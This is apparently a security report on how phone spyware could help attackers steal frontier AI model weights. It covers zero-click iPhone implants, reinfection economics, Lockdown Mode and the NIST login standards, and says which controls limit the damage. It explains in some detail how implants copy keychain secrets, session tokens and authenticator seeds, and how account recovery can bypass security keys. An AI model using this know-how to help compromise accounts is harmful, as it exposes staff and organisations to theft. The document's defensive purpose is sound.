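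Listening through a phone can also reveal passwords. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who worked on both RAND reports, described research in which malware on a phone used the microphone to work out a password that someone was typing on a nearby computer. The phone needs no connection to the computer, but the password would be of little use at a company that also requires a security key.

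### Why not use something cheaper?

Even if a phone is worth a lot, an attacker may have easier ways to get the same things. The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even amateurs, the weakest class of attacker on RAND's scale, could feasibly trick staff, use passwords left exposed, or exploit what former employees know. These methods rely on mistakes by people and companies, so they take little technical skill. The RAND team also cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which testers got sensitive information in 91% of attempts just by looking at screens and desks.

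By comparison, a single zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, can sell for $10,000 to $2.5 million, and an iPhone exploit chain needs several flaws.

Bribery might also be easier than hacking. Nevo gives the example of a company that grants 50 people full access to its model weights and is 98% confident in each of them. The chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one leaks the weights. The 98% figure is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but it shows how quickly small risks add up.

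Some secrets leak without any attack. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that researchers talked about their work at San Francisco parties and that outsiders could look through office windows. Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, accidentally added a magazine editor to a Signal chat about military plans (Fortune, 2025).

The main reply is that most of these methods need someone to make a mistake or agree to help. A well-defended developer trains its staff, gives them logins that resist phishing and cuts off their access when they leave. Some employees are hard to trick or bribe, and they may include the people an attacker most wants to reach, such as a senior researcher or the head of security. A zero-click implant doesn't need them to make a mistake or agree to help. Deibert told the Canadian committee that the operator can simply issue a command.

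An implant is also less likely to alert the company. An employee who refuses a bribe or notices a fake login page can report the attempt, but someone whose phone has processed an invisible message usually has nothing to report. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that attacks using zero-days are harder to detect. They cite a 2017 RAND finding that someone else publicly disclosed a flaw an average of 6.9 years after an exploit developer discovered it. That figure describes how long flaws stay secret, but an individual infection might come to light much sooner.

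An implant can make the cheaper methods work better. Private messages could give an attacker the details to make a trick convincing or a secret to use for blackmail. An implant can also supply current information, whereas a former employee's knowledge starts to go out of date when they leave.

This reply is convincing for intelligence agencies that want to reach a few particular people, but weaker for criminals. Shaheen and colleagues stress that advanced iPhone exploits now circulate among several groups, which should make them cheaper, but the ones that have spread so far fail on fully updated phones. Attackers with better exploits risk losing them with every use, because Apple can fix the flaws once somebody finds the evidence, so they have good reason to save them for people they can't reach in other ways. iVerify saw its suspicious crashes only on the phones of very high-value targets,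 which fits this pattern, although it could not prove that the crashes were attacks.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five points:

- **Duration.** Deibert speaks of persistent access, but a non-persistent implant disappears when the phone restarts. A few minutes may be enough to copy a keychain, whereas an attacker who wants to overhear a research discussion has to be on the phone when it takes place.
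- **Logins.** A copied keychain is valuable if company systems accept passwords and one-time codes from any machine. It is worth much less if they require a managed device and a key that can't leave its hardware.
- **Content.** iVerify's argument depends on how much work passes through the phone, while RAND's also covers what people say near it. A developer could keep work chat off phones and still lose a training method in a meeting.
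- **Onward paths.** In a full zero-trust design, a phone on the office Wi-Fi gains nothing from being there. But Rose and colleagues expect most organizations to run a mixture of zero trust and older defenses, so an infected phone might still find a way to other machines.
- **Detection.** Osborn and colleagues report that Google's gateways can usually act on a change in a device's status in less than a second. They can do this only after some source of data shows that something is wrong, and Cole argues that phones seldom provide such data. If he is right, a company has to rely mostly on the limits it set before the attack.

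## How long an implant lasts and what reinfection costs

Most of the iPhone implants researchers have recovered in recent years stop working when the phone restarts. An attacker who wants to listen to an engineer's meetings for a year therefore has to break into the same phone repeatedly, and every attempt risks exposing the exploit chain. Restarts matter little to an attacker who only wants to copy stored data.

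### Why implants live in memory

When an iPhone starts, each piece of startup software checks Apple's signature on the next piece before running it. Since iOS 15, the system files have also been on a sealed volume, so the phone can detect changes to them. *Trust Broken at the Core*, iVerify's analysis of Predator by Frielingsdorf and Hoganson, notes that nobody has publicly shown a way to make the system volume writable again since then.

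An exploit chain defeats the phone's protections by changing the kernel's working memory, so a restart erases those changes along with the implant. To return after a restart without reinfection, an implant needs a file that stays in storage, a way to make iOS run that file, and control of the kernel again. That usually takes at least one more flaw. Running ordinary program code is also difficult, because iOS blocks code without a valid signature. DarkSword's developers wrote every stage in JavaScript, which Safari already runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group says this meant they did not have to defeat the protections that enforce the signature requirement.

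A stored file is also evidence that an analyst can find. A restart erases a memory-only implant, although crash logs or traces of the original message may remain.

Some older implants survived restarts. The Pegasus version that researchers captured in 2016 replaced a system program that iOS launches at startup, so the phone ran the exploit again each time it came on. In 2021, Predator survived restarts by using Shortcuts, Apple's tool for automating tasks. Frielingsdorf and Hoganson compared that version with a 2023 sample of Predator's loader, the part that installs the rest, and found no code in the 2023 sample for surviving a restart, though operators could load such a module later. When the phone begins to shut down, the 2023 loader stops the spyware's programs and deletes them. While the phone stays on, the loader keeps checking for those programs and downloads them again if they are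 missing.

### The life of TriangleDB

Securelist describes how TriangleDB begins and ends:

1. The phone processes an invisible iMessage, the exploit chain takes over the kernel, and the implant loads into memory.
2. The implant reports to its server at intervals, or to a fallback server if the main one fails. Each report identifies the phone and includes whether iOS is set to download and install updates automatically.
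3. If the phone restarts, the implant disappears. To get back in, the operators have to send another message and run the whole chain again.
4. If the phone doesn't restart, the implant removes itself after 30 days. The operators can extend that period or remove the implant earlier.

When the reports stop, the operators can guess that the phone has restarted, although a phone that is switched off or has no signal also stops reporting. The update setting probably interests them because an update can remove the implant and fix the flaws they need to reinfect the phone. Kaspersky doesn't explain the 30-day limit. One plausible purpose is to remove an implant that has lost contact with its operators, since someone might otherwise find it.

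### How quickly attackers return

*Triple Threat* (Marczak, Scott-Railton et al., 2023) examined phones that NSO Group's customers had infected with Pegasus in 2022. On one phone, the attacker's email address appeared in the records of HomeKit, Apple's smart-home software, about eight minutes before the logs show Pegasus running. The technical part of a reinfection can therefore take only minutes. Most of the delay probably comes from the attacker noticing that the implant is gone and deciding to send the exploit again.

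The report also gives dates for repeated infections of two people at Centro PRODH, a Mexican human rights organization. Pegasus was active on the director's phone on June 22 and July 13, and on a colleague's phone on June 23, September 24 and September 29. It may have run on other days too. On June 22, a truth commission on past military abuses began its work with a ceremony at an army camp, and the September dates coincided with developments in a case the organization was working on. Marczak and colleagues think the timing suggests that the operator wanted to learn about the organization's work on abuses by the army.

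An attacker who picks dates like this doesn't need continuous access. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be the week before a model release or the days around a board meeting.

### What continuous access costs

A simple model shows what restarts cost an attacker who does want to listen all the time. Suppose that a phone restarts every R days, that each restart removes the implant, and that the attacker always succeeds in reinfecting the phone D days later. The share of time the attacker covers is

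(R − D) / R

or zero if D is at least as long as R. With weekly restarts and a one-day delay, the attacker covers (7 − 1) / 7, or about 86% of the time. With daily restarts and the same delay, the attacker covers none of it, because the phone restarts again just as the new implant would begin work.

Each infection also gives somebody a chance to discover the attack. If that chance is q each time, and the infections are independent, the chance of at least one discovery in n infections is

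1 − (1 − q)^n

There is no good public figure for q. If we assume it is 2% per infection, the cumulative probability over the 52 infections needed to keep up with weekly restarts for a year is 1 − 0.98^52, or about 65%.

The table applies both formulas to a year of access and adds a faster attacker who returns within an hour.

| Phone restarts | Infections in a year | Coverage if reinfection takes a day | Coverage if it takes an hour | Chance of discovery at 2% per infection |
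|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 12 | 97% | 99.9% | 22% |
| Every 7 days | 52 | 86% | 99.4% | 65% |
| Every day | 365 | 0% | 96% | 99.9% |

The last figure for daily restarts applies only to the faster attacker, since the slower one never gets a working implant and would presumably give up. Daily restarts look like a complete defense against the slower attacker but only a minor nuisance to the faster one, who would still have to run the exploit chain 365 times a year. The eight-minute case suggests that a determined operator could reinfect a phone in closer to an hour than a day.

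The discovery figures depend heavily on the assumed 2% risk per infection. At 0.2%, a year of weekly infections carries only about a 10% risk of discovery. The true risk per infection may be very low at a company that never examines its phones, and some spyware makers work to lower it. Marczak and colleagues found that the 2022 versions of Pegasus removed data from iPhone logs more thoroughly than earlier versions. The model also assumes that the risk depends on the number of infections. If an implant is more likely to be discovered while it is running, for example through its network traffic, frequent restarts add less risk than the table suggests.

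On the other hand, operators often use the same chain against many people. Reinfecting five phones weekly means 50 infections in ten weeks, which gives a 64% chance of discovery at the 2% rate. After one discovery, the attacker can lose the use of the chain on all five phones. After Marczak and colleagues gave Apple evidence from infected phones, Apple changed HomeKit in iOS 16.3.1 to reject the kind of message the attackers had sent. The researchers also used what they had learned about two of NSO Group's chains to find traces of a third.

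### Theft in a single pass

GHOSTBLADE, one of the DarkSword payloads, does not run continuously, so its operators don't need to maintain it on the phone. *Attackers Wielding DarkSword Threaten iOS Users* (2026), by the phone-security vendor Lookout, describes how the attack loads small programs into four system services, where they copy passwords, keys and documents to an accessible place. Another program, inside the process that draws the home screen, collects more data and uploads everything. The malware then deletes the copied data and exits. Lookout estimates that it spends seconds or at most minutes on the phone.

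A restart would rarely interrupt an attack this short. If the theft takes five minutes and the phone restarts once a day at an unrelated time, the chance that the restart falls during the theft is 5 in 1,440, or about 0.35%.

The attacker can also reinfect the phone once a month. Because phones keep old messages, each infection could collect most of what the owner has written since the last one. At the assumed 2% chance of discovery per infection, twelve infections give a 22% chance of discovery in a year, against 65% for an implant that the attacker has to replace every week. Monthly infections would miss messages that the phone deleted in between and everything that people said aloud.

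Some operators seem to have tried not to infect the same person twice. The Snapchat-themed site that delivered GHOSTKNIFE left a marker in the visitor's browser and did not attack if the marker was already there. The group that used GHOSTBLADE set the same marker but never checked it, and a comment in its code suggests the group didn't know whether the later stages needed the marker.

Russian intelligence may have been using the one-pass method as recently as autumn 2026. anoni.net's *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the security firm Sekoia into attacks through compromised or cloned websites in the United States, Ukraine, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria. For a week, the attackers also controlled code that thousands of sites load from a web analytics service. On iPhones, they took either browser cookies or full device data and left nothing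 installed. With moderate to high confidence, Sekoia attributes the campaign to APT29, a group widely linked to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. It thinks the attackers may have used the cookies to enter services such as webmail, so their access could have lasted longer than the few minutes they spent on the phone.

### Does restarting often help?

The US National Security Agency has advised people to turn their phones off and on once a week. Restarting weekly instead of monthly reduces a slow attacker's coverage by about 11 percentage points and a fast attacker's by less than one point. The larger effect is that the attacker has to run the chain about four times as often. Daily restarts would make the attacker run it much more often still, and a company that manages its staff's phones may be able to schedule the restarts instead of relying on people to remember.

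When a phone is restarted may matter more than how often. A restart just before a sensitive meeting removes a non-persistent implant and leaves the attacker little time to reinfect the phone, whereas a restart at 3 a.m. leaves several hours. Keeping phones out of the room is better because it works even if the implant survives restarts. Restarting, however often, does almost nothing against an implant that steals data in a single pass, so the company has to prevent the infection itself.

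### Updates

Updating a phone restarts it, which removes a memory-only implant. The update may also fix a flaw the attacker needs to reinfect the phone. An exploit chain fails if any stage fails, so Apple can protect a phone without fixing every flaw in the chain. Lookout says phones on the older iOS 18 line are safe from DarkSword if they run version 18.7.3 or later.

Attackers can also repair a chain one piece at a time. Apple fixed DarkSword's original browser flaw in iOS 18.6. The group behind the Snapchat-themed site at first had only the exploit for that flaw, but within days it added one for a different browser flaw, and later in November 2025 it extended the new exploit to iOS 18.7. The stages for escaping the sandbox and taking over the kernel stayed the same. After an update, an attacker may therefore need only one new exploit, which is much cheaper than a new chain.

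The best-equipped vendors also have spare chains. NSO Group's customers used at least three zero-click chains against iPhones in 2022. One was in use on the Centro PRODH phones from June 22 to September 29, at least 99 days. The next appeared in October, and Marczak and colleagues saw no successful use of it on iOS 16.1 or later. An update may permanently lock out an attacker who has only one chain, but a customer of a vendor with spares may regain access when the next chain is ready.

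Infecting phones that don't get updates has become much cheaper. Coruna, the kit that criminals were using in late 2025, exploits two flaws that Kaspersky had exposed in 2023. Lookout warned in April 2026 that DarkSword was available on public code-sharing sites, so attackers no longer needed to pay to find flaws or develop exploits. Sekoia says that vendors had fixed every flaw used in the APT29 campaign before it began. However, anoni.net could not find one of the fixes on the three Apple security pages it checked for iOS 16.7, an older line that Apple still maintained. If a company lets staff keep very old phones, installing every available update may not be enough to protect them.

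### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode blocks most types of message attachment, which zero-click attacks often rely on. According to Securelist, it can help protect against the attack that delivered TriangleDB. For a while in 2022, phones in Lockdown Mode also displayed warnings when someone tried to infect them with a Pegasus chain that went through HomeKit and then iMessage. The warnings later stopped, although the attacks apparently continued. Marczak and colleagues suspect that NSO Group had learned to recognize phones in Lockdown Mode and avoid setting off the warnings, but they never saw the chain succeed on a phone in that mode.

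Apple told TechCrunch in March 2026 that it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, head of Amnesty International's security lab, said his team had seen no evidence of one either (MacTrast, *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked*). In August, Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026) repeated that Apple had not seen such an attack.

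This evidence is good but has gaps. It covers only attacks that somebody detected, and Apple's statement is about commercial spyware, not tools that states build for themselves. Relatively few people use Lockdown Mode, and some attack tools, like Coruna, don't try to infect those who do, although this still keeps an at-risk employee safe from those tools.

*Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that on November 3, 2026, the security team Calif, which includes the German researcher Stefan Esser, posted a video of an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode. In the video, a malicious PDF sent over AirDrop, Apple's short-range file sharing, starts a jailbreak, which removes iOS's restrictions. The jailbreak is still there after the phone updates to iOS 27.2. Installing an update restarts the phone, so if the video is genuine, an attack on a current iPhone can survive a restart.

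The phone's user accepted the file, so this was not a zero-click attack, and it is unclear whether the jailbreak works on a phone that already has iOS 27.2. As of November 8, Calif had published no technical details and anoni.net had found no response from Apple. The news site MacTrast pointed out that such videos are easy to fake and that the jailbreak could have been in place before the recording began. Calif had said earlier that it was reporting the flaws to Apple. It concluded that Lockdown Mode helps but does not always work.

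### Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. It targets memory corruption, in which an attacker makes a program read or write memory it shouldn't touch. The chip gives each block of memory a small secret tag, and a program needs the matching tag to use that block. If the tags don't match, the chip blocks the access and iOS shuts the program down. The attacker doesn't gain control, and the crash may leave a record.

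Many exploit chains rely on memory corruption flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group puts three of the five flaws DarkSword uses on any one phone in this class. When Apple announced the protection, it reported that its researchers had tried to rebuild earlier real-world chains to get around it and failed with all of them.

That was Apple's own test, and publicly reported attacks do little to confirm or refute its result. Coruna, DarkSword and the iPhone chains in Sekoia's investigation all targeted iOS 18 or earlier. The iPhone 17 shipped with iOS 26, so none of them was aimed at a phone with Memory Integrity Enforcement. The iPhone 18 Pro in Calif's video should have that protection, so the attack, if genuine, would have overcome both Memory Integrity Enforcement and Lockdown Mode. Without technical details, nobody outside the team can tell whether the attack corrupted memory despite the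 tags or used a logic flaw, which the tags don't address.

A protection that attackers can sometimes beat still makes repeated reinfection risky for them. Suppose one attempt in four succeeds and each attempt, successful or not, has a 2% chance of being discovered. Keeping an implant on a phone that restarts weekly would then take about 208 attempts a year, with a 98.5% chance that at least one is discovered. Infecting the phone only once would take four attempts on average, and four attempts carry about an 8% chance of discovery.

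## Whether login codes and passkeys on a phone open company accounts

An attacker with a few minutes on a phone can copy login secrets stored there, and one who stays for weeks can also use secrets that never leave the phone. Whether either attacker can open a company account depends on how the company's staff log in.

The most useful benchmark is SP 800-63B, the US government's standard for logins. The current edition, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), uses three assurance levels. A password alone reaches level 1. Level 2 requires two different factors, such as a password and a code, and level 3 also requires a cryptographic key that software can't copy out of the hardware holding it. The standard binds federal agencies, not private companies, but NIST explains its reasoning. The threats it considers include malware on the user's own device that reads a code sent by text, exports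 login keys, or lets a remote attacker log in with a security key the owner has connected.

### What stays protected after the kernel falls

Apple says in *The Secure Enclave* that it designed the iPhone's secure hardware, also called the Secure Enclave, to protect data even after an attacker has compromised the kernel. Android phones most commonly protect keys with a special mode of the main processor, according to *KeyDroid* (2025), a study of key storage on Android. The keys stay inside that mode unless an attacker compromises it as well as the kernel.

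Google acknowledges in its Android documentation that a key nobody can extract doesn't provide much security if an attacker can use it at will. Phones therefore also check that the owner is present. An iPhone compares faces and fingerprints inside the Secure Enclave, as Apple explains in its security guide, so an implant shouldn't be able to fake a match just by controlling the kernel.

An app can also require this check before anyone reads one of its keychain entries. Apple's *Keychain data protection* states that the Secure Enclave performs the check and releases the entry to the kernel only if the owner passes. An implant that controls the kernel can presumably read the entry once it is released, so the check would delay the theft until the owner next used that login.

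Many entries have no such condition. Passwords saved in Safari are readable whenever the phone is unlocked. Login details for mail and Microsoft Exchange accounts, and passwords for virtual private networks (VPNs, which connect remote staff to a company's network), become readable at the first unlock after a restart. They stay readable when the phone locks again because apps need them in the background, so an implant could collect them from a locked phone.

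The passcode is probably a weaker check than face recognition. NIST says a device used to enter a PIN must be free of keystroke loggers, and Predator's iPhone version includes one. An implant that captured the passcode might let its operators pass some checks without the owner, although no published analysis shows an implant doing this.

### Codes sent by text

When a login service uses text-message codes, it generates a number and texts it to the user, who types it in. The phone holds no lasting secret, but an implant can read each code as it arrives, even when the phone is locked. NIST recommends hiding codes on the lock screen, which only protects against people who are looking at the phone.

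These codes are meant to protect accounts by traveling over a different channel from the login. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the same standard, allows both channels to end on one device if the device doesn't leak information between them without the user's participation, a condition that an infected phone fails.

An attacker usually also needs the password, which may be in the keychain. The standard requires each code to expire within ten minutes and work only once. Text codes are therefore of little use to a one-pass implant like GHOSTBLADE, because the codes in the old messages it takes have expired.

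Codes sent by text or phone call are the only login method NIST currently classes as "restricted". An organization that uses them has to offer an alternative, warn its users and plan for when it can no longer use them. For a company worried about implants, making a stronger method the default isn't enough if the login page still offers codes by text.

### Codes from an app

An authenticator app computes its codes from a secret it shares with the login service. In simplified form,

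code = the last six digits of f(K, T)

where K is the shared secret, T is a number that advances with the clock, typically every 30 seconds, and f is a cryptographic function that mixes them. The service does the same calculation and checks that the results match.

Guessing a login code is very unlikely to work, because NIST allows at most 100 consecutive failed attempts, which gives about a 1 in 10,000 chance against a million possible codes. But an attacker who copies K, the secret key used to generate the codes, can compute every future code on any computer, even months later, until somebody replaces the key. Copying K takes seconds, so an attacker can do it during a brief infection.

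How easily an implant can steal K, the secret that generates login codes, depends on the app. Many apps keep such secrets in ordinary keychain storage, which an implant can copy. An app can protect K better by requiring a face or fingerprint scan for each use. Even then, the code has to appear on the screen, where an implant that takes screenshots, as GHOSTKNIFE does, could capture that one code but not the secret needed to generate others.

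The attacker still needs the password, and the login service may detect unusual activity. A service should accept each code only once, and NIST suggests it may warn the user when someone tries the same code again. An attacker who computes fresh codes while the employee is asleep would seldom trigger that warning.

A breach at Retool, which makes software for building companies' internal tools, shows how much access copied secrets can give an attacker. In August 2023, several employees got texts about a supposed payroll problem, and one logged in to a fake page that also asked for a code. The attacker then phoned this employee, using an AI imitation of a real colleague's voice, and got a second code. The attacker used it to add their own device to the employee's account at Okta, the service that handled Retool's logins.

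The new device gave the attacker access to the employee's Google account. That account held all the secrets used to generate the employee's login codes, because Google's authenticator app had been copying them there. Retool used these codes for Google, Okta, its VPN and its internal systems. The attacker reached the administrative tools and took over the accounts of 27 customers, all in the cryptocurrency industry.

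Retool blamed Google for steering people into syncing their login codes and for giving company administrators no way to turn syncing off centrally. Google had said the feature was meant to improve two-factor login, TechTarget reports. Retool's complaint is reasonable, but the company had an interest in making it, since one code read out over the phone had been enough to enroll a stranger's device.

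The attacker in the Retool breach used no implant and got the secrets from a cloud copy. The breach shows how useful such secrets are to an attacker, but not how easily an implant can take them from a phone. Turning off syncing would have kept the secrets out of that Google account, but it would not protect a secret that an implant can read on the phone. Hardware security keys, which Retool also recommended, would help in both cases because there is no code to steal.

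### Push approvals

With push approvals, the login service sends a request to an app on the phone, and the owner approves it. The phone holds a key that identifies the app to the service. Depending on the app, that key may be in software, where an implant might copy it, or in secure hardware.

The older form of this method asked the owner to tap a button, sometimes after comparing two numbers. Attackers who already had a password learned to send repeated requests until the tired owner approved one. NIST no longer accepts that form. The owner now has to copy a number from one device to the other, for example by typing the number on the laptop's screen into the phone. Picking the number from a short list doesn't count, because the owner might guess right.

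Requiring the user to enter a number from the login screen into the phone's approval app stops an attacker who has only the password. It does much less against one who controls the phone, because the attacker starts the login on their own computer and can see the number there. They could then plausibly approve the login through the implant, depending mainly on whether the app requires a face or fingerprint each time, but published analyses don't describe an implant doing this. It would also be riskier than reading a texted code, since an unexpected request might light up the screen in front of the owner.

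### Passkeys that sync between devices

A passkey is a pair of keys. The website stores the public one, and the user's device signs each login with the private one, which the website never receives. On Apple devices, passkeys normally sync through iCloud Keychain, so a passkey made on one device appears on the owner's other devices.

Apple's *About the security of passkeys* says Apple designed the keychain to stay safe even if an attacker takes over the owner's account, breaks into iCloud, or works at Apple. It doesn't include a compromised phone among these situations. Google (2022) similarly promises that it can't read passkeys synced from Android phones, and that each phone encrypts its stored copy with a hardware-protected key. Both companies' encryption protects passkeys much better on a stolen phone than on an infected one.

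NIST treats any key that syncs as exportable, so synced passkeys can't go above level 2. None of the published analyses reports a stolen passkey, though TriangleDB copies the keychain's table of cryptographic keys. A copied passkey could be worse than a stolen code, because a passkey often replaces both the password and the second factor, and the attacker might need nothing else. The login service relies on a marker in the signed response to confirm that the owner showed a face or entered a passcode, and someone with a copied key could presumably produce the same marker.

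An attacker might also add a new device to the owner's keychain. Apple's *Secure keychain syncing* explains that an existing device can approve the new one, which then receives the synced entries. People who have lost all their devices can recover the keychain instead. Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* says this takes the account password, a reply to a text message and a security code, usually the device passcode. Apple destroys the stored copy after ten failed attempts, so an attacker can't keep guessing. But an implant that reads texts and logs keystrokes might capture all three. The attacker would then have a copy of the keychain on another machine, even after the phone restarted.

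Passkeys can also sync from a laptop to a phone. If an engineer creates a work passkey on a managed laptop signed in to a personal Apple account, the passkey may sync to a personal phone the company doesn't know about. An implant on that phone would then threaten a login that the company thinks is tied to the laptop.

A company's login service can refuse passkeys that can sync between devices, because the response sent when someone registers a passkey indicates whether it can sync. NIST tells federal agencies to use management software to keep work passkeys off unauthorized devices, and requires agencies to control the accounts that sync them.

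### Passkeys bound to one phone

Some companies' login apps create passkeys that stay in the phone's secure hardware, and these can qualify for NIST's level 3. NIST's *Change Log* records that the 2025 revision replaced that level's requirement for a "hardware-based authenticator" with a requirement for a key that can't be exported, which a phone can provide.

A company can confirm where a key is stored by using key attestation, in which a server checks signed evidence that the key is in secure hardware (Google, 2017). The server has to do the checking because an attacker who controls the phone can fake a pass on any check run there.

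An attacker can use such a passkey only while the implant is running, as with any key in secure hardware. The main obstacle during that time is what NIST calls authentication intent, the requirement that the owner respond explicitly to each login. Face recognition alone isn't enough, because the owner's face is in front of the camera throughout the day, so the owner also has to tap something. NIST accepts a button drawn on the screen, but an implant may control what the screen shows. The owner might think they are opening their calendar and instead approve the attacker's login. NIST lists this kind of misdirection among the threats from malware on a device, although none of the analyzed implants is known to have done it.

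Staff can also use a passkey on the phone to log in on a computer. The phone scans a QR code on the computer's screen, and Bluetooth confirms that the two devices are near each other. NIST caps the range at 240 meters, the longest it expects from Bluetooth, so the devices can be in different buildings. NIST also lets them reuse a connection they set up earlier. The proximity check mainly stops a distant fraudster from tricking someone whose phone is uncompromised. The company shouldn't rely on it when the attacker controls the phone, which is one of the two devices that perform the check.

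A device-bound passkey still limits the damage considerably compared with the secret an authenticator app uses to generate login codes. The attacker has to keep the implant running, usually has to wait for the owner to act, and leaves a record of each login at the company. They may then try to keep a session alive to avoid logging in again.

### Separate security keys

A security key stores its secret in its own hardware and signs a login only after the owner touches it. If an employee uses the key only with a laptop, an implant on the phone gets nothing from it. Learning the key's PIN doesn't help the attacker unless they also steal the key.

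The risk rises slightly if the employee plugs the key into the phone or holds it against the back, because the phone then passes messages between the key and the login service, and an implant might redirect a login the owner is making. NIST calls for a physical action for each login, which limits the attacker to moments when the owner is already touching the key. Both a security key and a phone's built-in passkey can meet level 3, so a company can't judge from the level alone how much damage an infected phone would do.

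Cloudflare (2022) describes the best-known test of security keys in a real attack. On July 20, 2022, at least 76 employees of the internet infrastructure company received texts on their work and personal phones within one minute. Some employees' relatives got them too. The texts linked to a copy of Cloudflare's Okta login page, at an address the attacker had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. The page sent whatever people typed straight to the attacker. It was also built to ask for a code from an authenticator app, which the attacker could have used before it expired.

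Three Cloudflare employees who received phishing texts entered their passwords on a fake login site. Cloudflare's logs showed that the attacker tried the correct passwords on the real login page and failed. Every application also required a security key, and the keys wouldn't work through the fake site. Cloudflare reset the three passwords about 47 minutes after the texts began and found no sign that the attacker had entered any system.

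Cloudflare's account of the incident promotes several of its own products, but the central claim doesn't depend on them, and the company buys its security keys from other companies. The incident is good evidence that a stolen password is of little use where every login also requires a security key. An attacker who had used a phone implant to copy the same passwords should have failed at the same point.

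The incident doesn't show how Cloudflare would have fared against a phone implant more generally, because the attacker never controlled an employee's phone. The attacker therefore couldn't use apps that were already logged in or tamper with a login made with a key connected to the phone. Cloudflare also doesn't describe any attempt to persuade its support staff to reset employees' keys.

### Recovery and help-desk resets

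People lose security keys, and the company has to let them back in. If it does so by sending a code to a phone number, an attacker who controls the phone may be able to log in without the key.

NIST's own rules leave some room for this. To recover an account that can log in at level 2, a user can do one of three things:

- Provide two recovery codes obtained by different methods.
- Provide one recovery code and log in with a single factor that still works.
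- Repeat the original identity check.

A user can write down a code in advance, receive one from the service by text, call, email or post, or have the service send one to a trusted contact. The same rules cover most accounts that can log in at level 3. The service has to compare the owner's face or another physical trait with the one on record only if the owner originally passed the strictest identity check, which is done in person.

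Suppose an engineer's account requires a security key but also has a password. An implant on the engineer's phone copies the password from the keychain and reads a recovery code sent by text. On a plain reading, those two items satisfy the second option, so the attacker can register a new security key without having the engineer's. A company can follow the standard and still avoid this, because it chooses which recovery methods to offer.

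Two codes sent to the same phone, one by text and one by email, wouldn't be enough, because both count as the same method. A saved code would count as a second method. NIST intends people to keep saved codes offline, but some will put them in a notes app or photograph them. GHOSTBLADE takes the Notes database, and TriangleDB can collect the text a phone has recognized in photos.

NIST also requires the service to notify the user of every recovery. These notices may arrive on the infected phone, where the attacker can see them, but the employee has a fair chance of noticing them. For an account that allows level 3 login, the service must also send a letter by post. The letter is hard for an implant to intercept, but it will usually arrive after the attacker has had several days in the account.

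Help desks are harder to assess because they depend on people's judgment. NIST allows account recovery through a support agent if the organization has analyzed and documented the risk. It lists dishonest support workers among the threats to accounts, but honest ones can also make mistakes. If the agent confirms a caller's identity by texting a code to the employee's number, the implant can give the attacker that code. If the agent asks personal questions, the employee's messages probably contain the answers. Calling the employee back is somewhat better, since the employee would normally pick up, and no implant described earlier is known to answer calls in the owner's place.

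Recognizing an employee's voice is no longer good evidence of who is calling. The caller in the Retool attack imitated a colleague convincingly and knew the office floor plan, coworkers' names and the company's internal processes. Retool doesn't say how the attacker learned these details. An implant could collect the same material from a phone's microphone and chat history, including samples of the voice to imitate. NIST bars voice matching as a way of logging in.

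The simplest remedy is to make recovery rare. NIST encourages users to register at least two ways of logging in, so an employee with a spare security key can replace a lost one without going through recovery. If both are lost, the company can require a visit to an office, or have a manager who knows the person confirm the request in a way that doesn't involve the employee's phone. Delaying recovery also helps, because it gives the real employee time to see the notification. A consumer service couldn't do all this for a billion users, but an AI developer with a few thousand staff can probably do it for everyone, and certainly for people with access to sensitive research.

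### What each method yields

If sensitive systems accept logins only from managed laptops, an attacker gains less from every method. That rule doesn't cover whatever the company lets staff open on their phones, which at many companies means email, chat and the calendar.

The table assumes that an implant has full control of the phone's operating system but hasn't broken its secure hardware. Entries marked "possibly" are gains that follow from how the method works, but no published analysis shows an implant achieving them.

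| Login method | What the implant yields | Does it still work after the implant is gone? | Control that removes the yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message codes | Each code as it arrives; the attacker usually also needs the password | No | Stop accepting text codes, including as a fallback |
| App-generated codes | The secret behind all future codes if the app keeps it where the kernel can reach it, otherwise single codes from the screen; the attacker usually also needs the password | Yes, if the attacker copied the secret | Replace codes with security keys |
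| Push approvals | Possibly an approved login; the attacker usually also needs the password | Only if the app's key can be copied | Replace approvals with security keys |
| Synced passkeys | Possibly a copy of the passkey, which may be a complete login | Yes | Refuse passkeys that can sync, or keep them off phones through managed accounts |
| Passkeys bound to the phone | Possibly a login through the phone, usually when the owner approves something | No | Bind the passkey to a managed laptop instead |
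| Security key used with the phone | Possibly a redirected login while the owner is touching the key | No | Use the key only with managed laptops |
| Security key used only with a laptop | Nothing | No | None needed |
| Recovery through a phone number | Possibly a new login method registered to the attacker | Yes | Register a spare security key and require in-person recovery |

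## What stolen sessions and personal accounts give without a new login

When staff log in, the service issues a session token. Their apps and browsers then present this token instead of a password or security key, so staff only need to log in occasionally. An attacker who copies the token from a phone may be able to skip the login. Personal accounts can also give an attacker access to a company, because people and their browsers save work passwords in them.

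### How session tokens work

After a service checks someone's login, it creates a token, usually a long random string or a signed record, and sends it to the browser or app. A browser stores the token in a cookie, a small piece of data that it sends with each later request to that site. Mobile apps often hold a short-lived token that they send with every request and a second token that they use to get a replacement when the first expires. The second usually lasts much longer, so it is more useful to an attacker.

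On an iPhone, browsers keep cookies in their own files, and apps generally keep tokens in the keychain or in their own folders. An implant that controls the kernel can read all of these.

A strong login doesn't protect a session token that is stolen afterwards. A security key signs a challenge when the employee logs in, but using an ordinary token doesn't require the key, so anyone who presents the token gets the session.

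Each service decides how long its tokens last. In late 2023, Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, announced in *October Customer Support Security Incident* that sessions in its administrators' console would by default end after 12 hours, or after 15 minutes without activity, to match NIST's Authenticator Assurance Level 3. Phone apps tend to keep people logged in for weeks or longer, because few people would put up with logging in every morning.

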